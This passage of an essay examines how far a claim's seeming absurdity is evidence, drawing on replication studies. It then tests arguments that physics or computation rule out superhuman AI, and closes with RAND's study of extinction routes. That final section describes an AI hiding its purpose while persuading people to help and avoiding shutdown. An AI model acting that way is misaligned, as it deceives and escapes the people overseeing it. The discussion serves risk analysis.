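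Vivid detail can make a claim seem more probable, although adding detail never raises a claim's probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break could also happen without an invasion.

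People make the opposite mistake when they reject the engineer's general claim because they find the story far-fetched. If there are 15 separate ways for the dam to fail, each with a probability of about 0.3%, the total is about 4.5%. A critic who shows that debris could never block the spillway removes only one-fifteenth of that. Similarly, an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of the premises of an argument about AI can be too low if the conclusion could come about in other ways. The critic does better by finding a fault that all the stories share. For example, if the owners have permanently drained the reservoir, the dam can't cause a flood in any of the 15 ways.

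The engineer still needs some reason to think that the dam could fail at all, and the lack of a theory ruling it out is not such a reason. In 1799 no accepted theory ruled out a furry animal with a duck's bill, but none ruled out one with a parrot's beak or a swordfish's snout either, and most animals that people could invent do not exist. Being new to zoologists was no good reason to believe or disbelieve in such an animal, but they also had a platypus skin, which gave them some reason to believe in the platypus.

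## Whether the impression of strangeness is evidence in itself

Some claims strike people as absurd before they can say why. In the same way, an antiques dealer may feel sure that a vase is a fake and only later notice that the glaze is wrong. Her feeling is evidence if she gets it more often from fakes than from genuine vases. We can treat it like the result of a medical test that is sometimes wrong.

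Suppose 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones strike somebody as absurd. The likelihood ratio of this reaction is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds that a claim is true fall to a third of what they were. A credence of 50% would fall to 25%, and a credence of 10% to about 3.6%. Even a fairly good sense of the absurd therefore can't justify a credence of one in a million by itself.

How much an impression of strangeness counts as evidence depends on the person's experience of the subject. A dealer's sense that a vase is fake is good evidence if he has handled thousands of vases and later found out which ones were fakes. Someone who has never studied quantum mechanics will probably find the true statements about it as absurd as the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the impression is almost no evidence either way. The King of Siam could reliably judge claims about water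 in Siam, but not claims about water in a Dutch winter.

Learning more about a subject can change how people react to a strange claim. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* describes research in which students and other members of the public read a news article about a study of psychotherapy for weight loss. The therapy was either cognitive behavioural therapy, which might plausibly help, or "psychic reinforcement therapy", which the researchers had made up. People believed the far-fetched result less when somebody explained why the treatment was implausible.

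### Counting one doubt twice

Suppose the person in the example finds a claim absurd whenever nothing like it has happened before, and never otherwise. The 30 true and 90 false claims that sound absurd are then the ones without a precedent. If they know a claim has no precedent, their credence in it should be 25%. Noticing that it also sounds absurd should not change this, because every unprecedented claim sounds absurd to them, whether or not it is true. If they multiplied the odds by one third again because the claim sounds absurd, they would get 1 to 9, or 10%, although a quarter of such claims are true.

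*Replications in Comparative Cognition* calls the sheer implausibility of precognition the clearest indicator that Bem's results would not replicate. Precognition is implausible mainly because it conflicts with physics. A reader who has already given it a tiny prior for that reason would be counting the conflict twice if they lowered the prior further because the idea sounds silly.

The overlap is often only partial. The dealer's unease might reflect something she has noticed but not yet put into words, in which case it adds to what she has already counted. Once she traces the unease to a fault in the glaze, she should count the fault instead. If she checks the glaze, the base and the weight and finds nothing wrong, she should rely less on the unease.

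### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) discusses people's habit of judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble what they consider typical. He accepts that this often works, since most objects do fall down rather than up, but describes three situations in which it misleads people.

People sometimes know a law that should override their first impression. Somebody who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd it seems for an object to fall upwards. Yudkowsky also mentions the American radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in a radio telephone company. They called it absurd and deliberately misleading to say that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers at AT&T did so in 1915.

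People may also have abstract evidence, such as statistics, that should outweigh the impression. Yudkowsky's example is the finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because they know that medicine cures. Economists dispute that finding, so some of this resistance may be justified, but anyone who rejects the finding should do so because of the studies.

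The third situation matters most for predictions. People get their sense of what is normal from the world they know, but that world may change on the surface while its laws stay the same. Yudkowsky thinks this happens over periods of about fifty years. He claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse at predicting the future than maximum entropy, which here means spreading one's credence evenly over the possibilities.

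He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century violated the conservation of energy. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it in 1850, and that physicists kept the law only by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction is fair, but the revised law still rules out perpetual motion machines.

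### Were the examples selected?

Another commenter agreed that the heuristic does badly on things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, but called them "a highly self-selected sample". He doubted that it would do worse than ignorance on all the predictions people made in 1900. Suppose people in 1900 dismissed 1,000 predictions as absurd and 20 of them came true. A historian who collected only those 20 would find that the dismissals were wrong every time, although a credence of 2% in each of the 1,000 predictions would have been well calibrated.

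Yudkowsky's examples show how often true predictions sound absurd, but to get a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often false ones do. If 99% of the false predictions about the year 2000 would have sounded absurd in 1900, and 95% of the true ones would have too, then sounding absurd was almost no evidence against a prediction. If only 50% of the true ones would have, it was some evidence. Yudkowsky may be right about the distant future, but his examples of true predictions can't establish that.

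His claim also depends on how confident people are when they call something absurd. One way to score forecasters is to multiply together the credences they gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives ten predictions a credence of 1% each, and one comes true. The score is 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009. A forecaster who professed ignorance by giving each prediction 50% would score only about 0.001, and one who gave each 10% would score about 0.039. The first forecaster was ten times too sceptical about these predictions but still scored better than the one who professed ignorance. The table shows how many absurd-sounding predictions have to come true before a credence of 50% scores better.

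| Credence in each "absurd" prediction | Share that must come true for 50% to score better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than about 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than about 10% |
| 1 in a million | more than about 5% |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He thought that a lack of surface plausibility is some evidence against a claim, but that it can never justify such a low probability for a prediction about the distant future. This seems right, and it keeps the sound part of Yudkowsky's argument without treating the heuristic as useless.

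### When may one stop at "that's absurd"?

The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader worried that he had offered little argument except that the project was absurd. Alexander believes in things that many people find absurd, such as the multiverse and the risk from AI, so he needed to explain why absurdity counted against Neom but not against them.

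*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* argues that every argument relies on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. For example, a calculation that Neom would cost ten times its budget assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. A study of Saudi building costs could support that assumption, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned them all.

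Alexander suggests that a writer stop at the first level where readers agree. Hardly any of his readers thought Neom would work, so he could point to it without arguing against it. A writer can't do this when readers disagree. When Alexander was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception with studies, and the sceptics whose rebuttals he found merely laughed at the idea. That was no help to someone who wanted to know what was wrong with the studies. Alexander also worries that readers who already found Neom absurd will take his agreement as further evidence. He had only the same reaction as they did, so this would be another case of double counting.

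Knowing when to stop is harder if you are thinking alone. Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can record their predictions and check the results. If things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing claims too soon. By the table above, they would even do better to say "I don't know". They can also reconsider when somebody they trust gives them contrary facts, and occasionally investigate something they feel sure of.

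Finally, they can ask why the claim came to their attention. If you pick the number 282,058 for no reason, you can dismiss the idea that a random draw from a million numbers will produce it. Neom deserves more thought because a government says it is possible and planned to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss the project, Alexander has to explain why a government would do that if it can't work, and he suggests a ruler's megalomania and other people's fear of objecting. He says he dislikes such explanations because people can invent a motive for anyone they disagree with. But in Bayesian terms he is asking how probable the announcement would be if the project were hopeless, which is what Mill recommended for any strange report.

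### Surprising results in psychology

Replications in psychology let us check how often surprising findings hold up. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three journals. Of the 97 that had originally found a positive result, 35 again gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. Effects rated as more surprising tended to replicate less often, with a rank correlation of −0.244 between surprisingness and successful replication, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none.

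A correlation of this size would arise, for example, if 24% of the more surprising half of the studies replicated and 48% of the less surprising half. Being in the surprising half would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.56, which is weaker evidence than the ratio of one third in the example above. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.327 for the p-value. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. The collaboration described this part of the analysis as exploratory and looked at each characteristic separately, so surprise may partly carry the same information as the others. A reader who has already allowed for a weak p-value should therefore discount less for surprise.

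Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict the outcomes of 27 replications from short descriptions. Fourteen of the replications had succeeded, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. The published version, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), reports that participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% if they also knew how strong the original evidence was. If they had been equally accurate for studies that replicated and studies that didn't, one person's doubt based on the description would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.41/0.59, or about 0.7, which would lower a credence of 50% only to 41%.

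The group as a whole did much better:

| Average opinion of the group | Replicated | Failed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that it would replicate | 9 | 1 | about 8 |
| Divided | 5 | 8 | about 0.6 |
| Confident that it would fail | 0 | 4 | 0 in this sample |

The zero comes from only four studies. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in Laplace's rule, would raise it to about 0.2. These figures also combine participants who knew only the description with those who knew the strength of the evidence, so they don't measure strangeness alone. Still, averaging many people's opinions seems to remove some of their individual errors, though it would not remove an error they all shared.

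Later studies are less encouraging about quick impressions. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared people's predictions about early pandemic research with the results of 29 replications. After discussion, beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, which was not a significant difference. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting success for every claim would have been 66% accurate. The participants' forecasts were only weakly correlated with the outcomes.

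In April 2026 the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* announced the results of a much larger programme, in which about half of 164 papers replicated. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the programme's prediction markets correctly predicted the outcomes of about 73% of 37 replications, and its discussion groups about 68%. These forecasters could draw on much more than a feeling of surprise. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants with relevant expertise classified 84% of 25 claims correctly, and those who considered a broader range of reasons did better.

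A formula sometimes predicts replication as well as people do. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets with a model based on the statistical strength of the original finding. It scores both by average squared error, so lower is better, and constant forecasts of 50% would score 0.25. In economics the model scored 0.188 and the markets 0.226, but in social science the model scored 0.217 and the markets 0.190. Human judgement therefore adds information in some fields, though traders consider more than how strange a finding sounds.

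### From psychology to technology

These results may not apply to claims about future technology. Journals like surprising findings, and Hoogeveen and colleagues blame a culture that strives for newsworthy results. If editors accept surprising results on weaker evidence, then surprise becomes a sign of weak evidence among published studies. De Forest's claim about transatlantic speech had not gone through this kind of selection. Companies and newspapers also like to surprise people, but they select claims in other ways, so the likelihood ratio of surprise could be higher or lower for the claims they publicize.

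Ordinary people have also spent their lives watching how others behave, the subject of most of these experiments. Nobody has comparable experience of machines that don't exist yet. Even experts do worse on less familiar subjects, according to earlier work reviewed in the study of pandemic research. Prediction markets were right about 73% of published findings in the social and behavioural sciences, but only 50% of 22 tests that applied established theories in a new context. In a survey about five experiments on mice, none of which replicated, experienced cancer researchers predicted statistical significance correctly only 30% of the time.

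A replication also repeats an experiment under conditions as close as possible to the original ones, usually within a few years. A prediction about technology may concern the world after decades of change, and Yudkowsky thinks impressions mislead in that situation. To measure how badly they mislead, researchers would need a complete set of old predictions and a record of how absurd people found each one at the time. They couldn't ask people today, because people today already know, for example, that aeroplanes fly.

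## Superhuman AI and the limits set by physics, chemistry and computation

Arguments for an AI catastrophe usually begin with the claim that machines could outperform people at most intellectual work. If this claim conflicted with mathematics or physics as directly as perpetual motion does, we could reject the argument without examining the rest of it. Several authors think there is such a conflict. As with any alleged conflict, we can ask which law they rely on, how they derive the impossibility, what else they assume and whether the law applies to the case.

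### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about systems that derive truths of arithmetic from fixed axioms, as a computer program might. If such a program is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence G that it can't prove. Roughly, G states that the program does not prove G.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can see that G is true, so the human can do something that the program can't. Since the same argument applies to every program, he concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and inferred that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

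Gödel's theorem is as secure as anything in mathematics, but Lucas also has to assume that the human knows the program is consistent. Otherwise the human knows only that G is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. It is very hard to tell whether a program complicated enough to match a mathematician is consistent, and great logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

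Even if Lucas were right, a machine that couldn't prove one particular sentence about itself might still design better aircraft than any engineer. His argument therefore gives no reason to lower one's credence in superhuman AI.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, imply that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases. This seems to rule out a general-purpose learner.

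Suppose a lamp has been on for two days and a learner has to predict the third. Two of the eight possible three-day patterns begin with "on, on", and one of these ends with the lamp on and the other with it off. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and it would still be 50% after a million days. Laplace's rule gives a different answer because it spreads credence evenly over the possible chances of an event rather than over sequences, which makes repetitive sequences more probable.

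The theorems apply equally to brains, so if they prevented machines from learning in our world, they would also prevent children from learning to talk. Both can learn because the world contains regularities, and a learner that expects the right kind of regularity will do well. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. He adds that a good model exists for any particular computable function, though nobody may ever find the right design for general intelligence.

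*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A system's average score depends on how much weight each task gets, and the lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. Suppose a system scores 95% on legal questions and 10% on reading old handwriting. Its average is 52.5% if both tasks count equally and 10% if only handwriting counts. Anyone who claims that a system is generally intelligent therefore has to specify the tasks. But the result doesn't rule out a machine that beats the best humans at every task on a long list.

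### Learning to behave like a human

A recent proof aims more directly at today's methods. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to show that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes. She can draw as many samples as she wants from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a human might do in it. She has to find a program A of limited size that satisfies

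Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. Dr. Ingenia therefore only has to do slightly better than random guessing, and she is allowed to fail most of the time.

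The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies labelled data and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin.
2. Earlier work showed that no fast method can tell which is the case, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on the labelled data and test the resulting program on fresh samples.
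4. If the program beats the coin, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts fail, then almost certainly none does.
5. Her method would thus solve a problem that no fast method can solve, so she can't have one.

Without a fast method, the number of steps a computation takes can grow exponentially. If each extra binary digit in the description of a situation doubled the number of steps, a 300-digit description would require about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind.

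Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof runs her method on arbitrary data. A method could work well on human behaviour, which is highly structured, but fail on the data in Perfect-vs-Chance. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn *everything* that a fast program can do, which computer scientists already knew.

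He also points out that if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout, the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Computers learned to do this more than a decade ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains something unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that a learner's failure to predict such messages would not be interesting, and that it is far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues also set out to refute the claim that it is inevitable, and they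 could still be right about that.

Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so at least some human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that this success is limited to simple situations and can't scale up, but their argument for that limit relies on the flawed theorem.

The proof is also about machines that resemble humans, and the catastrophe argument doesn't require that resemblance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that a machine can reach human-like judgements by entirely non-human means. A machine's results can also differ from a human's. For example, the best chess programs win while making moves that no grandmaster would make.

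### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible for another reason. They describe the human organism and its surroundings as a complex system that changes its own behaviour over time and depends on context, and they say nobody can model such a system adequately. They conclude that no computer can do what the system does, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement models.

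The argument relies on non-ergodicity, illustrated with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have over £13,000 on average, because a few win enormous sums, while the typical player has about 52 pence. The average over many players is therefore a bad guide to what will happen to one player. Similarly, a program trained on past data may fail when the world changes.

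This difficulty means machine learning isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it doesn't make success impossible. People, too, have only past experience to learn from in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that a machine can match human abilities only by modelling the system that produces them, but engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without an adequate model of a bird.

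Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive against some arguments on the other side. One is that a computer can do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They reply that the claim about universal computers is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the initial state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. Another argument is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They point out that this theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. So even if simulating a brain is possible in principle, we can infer little from that about what engineers will achieve.

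### Energy and the brain

Physics does limit how efficient a computer can be. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at this minimum would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. By a common rough estimate, neurons exchange up to 10¹⁵ signals a second, so each signal costs several million times the minimum for one bit. The brain is therefore nowhere near the limit.

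The brain shows that about 1.4 kilograms of matter can support human intelligence on about 20 watts, and no known law makes human intelligence the maximum. Brains evolved under limits that don't apply to machines, since they had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could find. Today's computers need far more power than a brain for many tasks, so critics reasonably ask whether superhuman AI would be affordable. But a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so a machine could be far less efficient than a brain and still run.

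None of these arguments shows that accepted theory conflicts with the claim that machines could outperform people. The theory doesn't rule this out, but it also gives us no way to predict whether or when anyone will build such machines.

### What machines could do in late 2026

Machines already outperform people in some areas. Programs have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s and the best Go players since 2016. In September 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that its models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). His word alone is weak evidence because he sells these models, but scores on standard tests have also risen quickly.

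Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the tests measure general ability. One test, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well models fix real software bugs. Leading models scored about 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because those solutions were in their training data. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that other researchers built from code that included private commercial projects. Newer models soon more than doubled that score.

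The same audit also found mistakes that made the models look worse. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. Because memorised answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it, the audit shows that the score is less informative, but not that the models' true ability is low.

Other measures have different faults. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Models that grade other models tend to favour long answers. Stronger evidence comes from tasks for which no answer existed beforehand, such as a game against a live opponent or a new mathematical proof that others can check.

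AI's record in everyday work is mixed. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code often ignores the design of the wider system and causes outages once companies deploy it. But they also call language models very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. A machine that beats experts at one task may still make mistakes that a trainee would avoid at another. Superhuman performance in several fields therefore doesn't amount to superhuman performance in most, though this unevenness doesn't show that the remaining gaps are permanent.

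### General relativity from a falling apple

Some writers attribute much stronger powers to a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans, and these powers are more likely to conflict with established theory. In a 2008 story, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not favour the theory over Newton's, but would have it "under direct consideration".

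The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that the frames can't support this. Under Newton's law of gravity, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel, and a slight breeze would have a far greater effect. (titotal gives a smaller distance for the apples' movement, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) A viewer would see only that both apples accelerate downwards together, which could be because the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

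General relativity is even harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its effects on a slowly falling object are typically less than one part in a billion. Astronomers confirmed the theory by observing a slow shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, neither of which is visible in a video of an apple.

If two theories predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing those pixels doesn't change the odds between the theories. A better reasoner can't change this, because the limit is in the data. A large amount of data doesn't help unless it bears on the right question. This is the problem with a reply defenders sometimes give, that a few frames contain megabytes of information while the equations of physics fit into a much smaller file. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which has many pixels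 but shows nothing of the room.

Simplicity doesn't support the strong claim either. If general relativity needed a program 100 bits longer than the program for a cruder theory that fits the frames equally well, Solomonoff's scheme would give it about 1/10³⁰ of the cruder theory's weight, and the frames wouldn't change that ratio.

Yudkowsky's claim is more defensible if it means only that a superintelligence might write down the equations of general relativity as one possibility among a vast number. Falling objects can suggest the idea, since Einstein started towards the theory from the observation that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. But the superintelligence could not have good reason to believe the equations. titotal adds that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's,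 so they could not be evidence for either theory.

So the claim that an AI could *know* general relativity from three frames deserves very low credence, because three frames are too little evidence to establish the theory. The catastrophe argument doesn't depend on this claim. Today's systems train on physics textbooks, so they start with the results of centuries of experiments, and titotal accepts that a real AI would be much less constrained than the imaginary one. The need for evidence still matters for discoveries that nobody has made yet. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. An AI that needs a new measurement must also obtain the equipment and wait for the result.

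### Predicting the distant future

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If an error δ doubles every d days, a forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size Δ, which takes

t = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

Suppose a forecaster measures temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, can tolerate errors of 3.2 degrees, and finds that errors double every two days. The forecast stays usable for five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only about ten doublings, or 20 days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow much faster, and meteorologists think daily weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead, however good the instruments.

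A superintelligence might use data better than people do, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three years from now. It very probably couldn't plan every conversation and market movement ten years ahead either, which is a problem for any argument that relies on it doing so. Landgrebe and Smith note that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment.

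However, many things are predictable despite chaos. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead, and Paris will predictably be warmer in July than in January. People also achieve goals without detailed forecasts, by watching what happens and adjusting. A chess grandmaster can't predict the board 30 moves ahead, but can be almost certain of beating a beginner. An AI that pursued a goal in this way would need to respond to events better than its opponents, and chaos doesn't prevent that. So what we know about chaos conflicts with perfect long-range foresight, but an argument for catastrophe doesn't have to assume such foresight.

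### Molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology is a harder case, because scientists have disagreed about whether it conflicts with chemistry. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. With enough such steps, an assembler could build complicated objects, including a copy of itself.

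Copying would make the technology powerful. In Drexler's example, a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds has 68 billion descendants after ten hours. He warned that such machines might escape and consume living things, a possibility that became known as grey goo.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction typically involves about 5 to 15 atoms in a space roughly a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. To control it, he thought, an assembler would need a finger for each atom, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached.

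Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where the atoms would react as in ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in the order a gene specifies, without a finger for every atom.

In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry but said that they need water, which restricts what they can make. Living things produce wood and bone but not steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that machinery would guide the molecules in a dry environment, and cited his published calculations.

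Smalley's argument about fingers shows a conflict with background knowledge, but in a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. The online post *grey goo is unlikely* mentions the view that Smalley made up an unworkable approach and then argued against it. Smalley's later point about water is better. It shows that ribosomes are a weak precedent for dry assemblers, though it doesn't prove that such assemblers are impossible.

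In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered the dispute in *A Matter of Size*, a review of the country's nanotechnology programme. It found that scientists could do theoretical calculations about the systems Drexler proposed but couldn't reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, how many errors they would make, or how fast and efficient they would be. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee treated his proposal as undemonstrated rather than chemically impossible.

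Experimenters have since made limited progress. They can push single atoms across a surface, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a sharp tip to remove one silicon atom from a crystal and put another in its place. Nobody has published a demonstration of the kind of self-copying machine Drexler described. Yudkowsky has nevertheless suggested that a superintelligence might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines of diamond-like carbon that multiply using sunlight and air.

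titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examines the research behind this suggestion. The review draws on the advice of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who has worked on building structures by mechanically placing atoms. The technical obstacles are considerable, and much of the work has consisted of computer simulations. titotal simulates matter at this scale professionally but disclaims specific expertise in the topic. A simulation can show that a reaction is plausible, but experimenters still have to make a tip with the right atoms at its end, keep it from changing, and repeat the step millions of times.

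Some limits apply to any small replicator. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that large temperature differences can't persist over very short distances, so a microscopic machine couldn't melt material as a 3D printer does. Heat takes several seconds to spread through a millimetre of water, but less than a ten-millionth of a second through a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Replicators also need raw materials, and a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. If nothing stopped it, a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria have existed for billions of years without coming close to this, so fast copying doesn't by itself show that a machine would overrun the planet.

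Different versions of the claim therefore deserve different credences:

| Claim | Main ground for doubt |
|---|---|
| Molecular machines can copy themselves | none, since bacteria do it |
| Assemblers can control every atom with a separate finger | conflict with chemistry |
| Dry, rigid assemblers can build complex objects | absence of a demonstrated mechanism |
| An AI could perfect such assemblers without experiments | conflict with what data can determine |

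Drexler defends the third claim. A small number of researchers have searched for a working method with limited tools, and they have not found one. Their failure is some evidence against the claim, but much weaker evidence than a law that ruled it out. A credence of a few per cent or a few tens of per cent could be reasonable. To justify a credence of one in a million, a critic would have to find a physical principle that every version of the claim violates.

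Nanotechnology is only one way an AI might harm people, so ruling it out would remove only the part of the probability of harm that depends on it. The same was true of each force Wegener suggested for continental drift. Only someone whose whole argument rested on nanotechnology would have to abandon that argument.

### Known routes to extinction

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, asked whether an AI could cause human extinction by means that are already familiar. Their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, looked at nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

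The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to refute it. They ignored disasters that would leave survivors able to rebuild the population. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

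They concluded that nuclear war might kill billions of people but probably not everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there wouldn't be enough to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered pathogens a plausible route to extinction, though a very difficult one. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could restore the population. Communities would also isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too.

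The team thinks ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could, but someone would have to manufacture them on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI in any of these scenarios would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Power stations and chip factories depend on human workers, so an AI that killed those workers too early would probably cause its own shutdown.

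The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The RAND study also asked what a more capable AI could do. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident, and writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. The team failed to confirm its hypothesis for two of the three threats.

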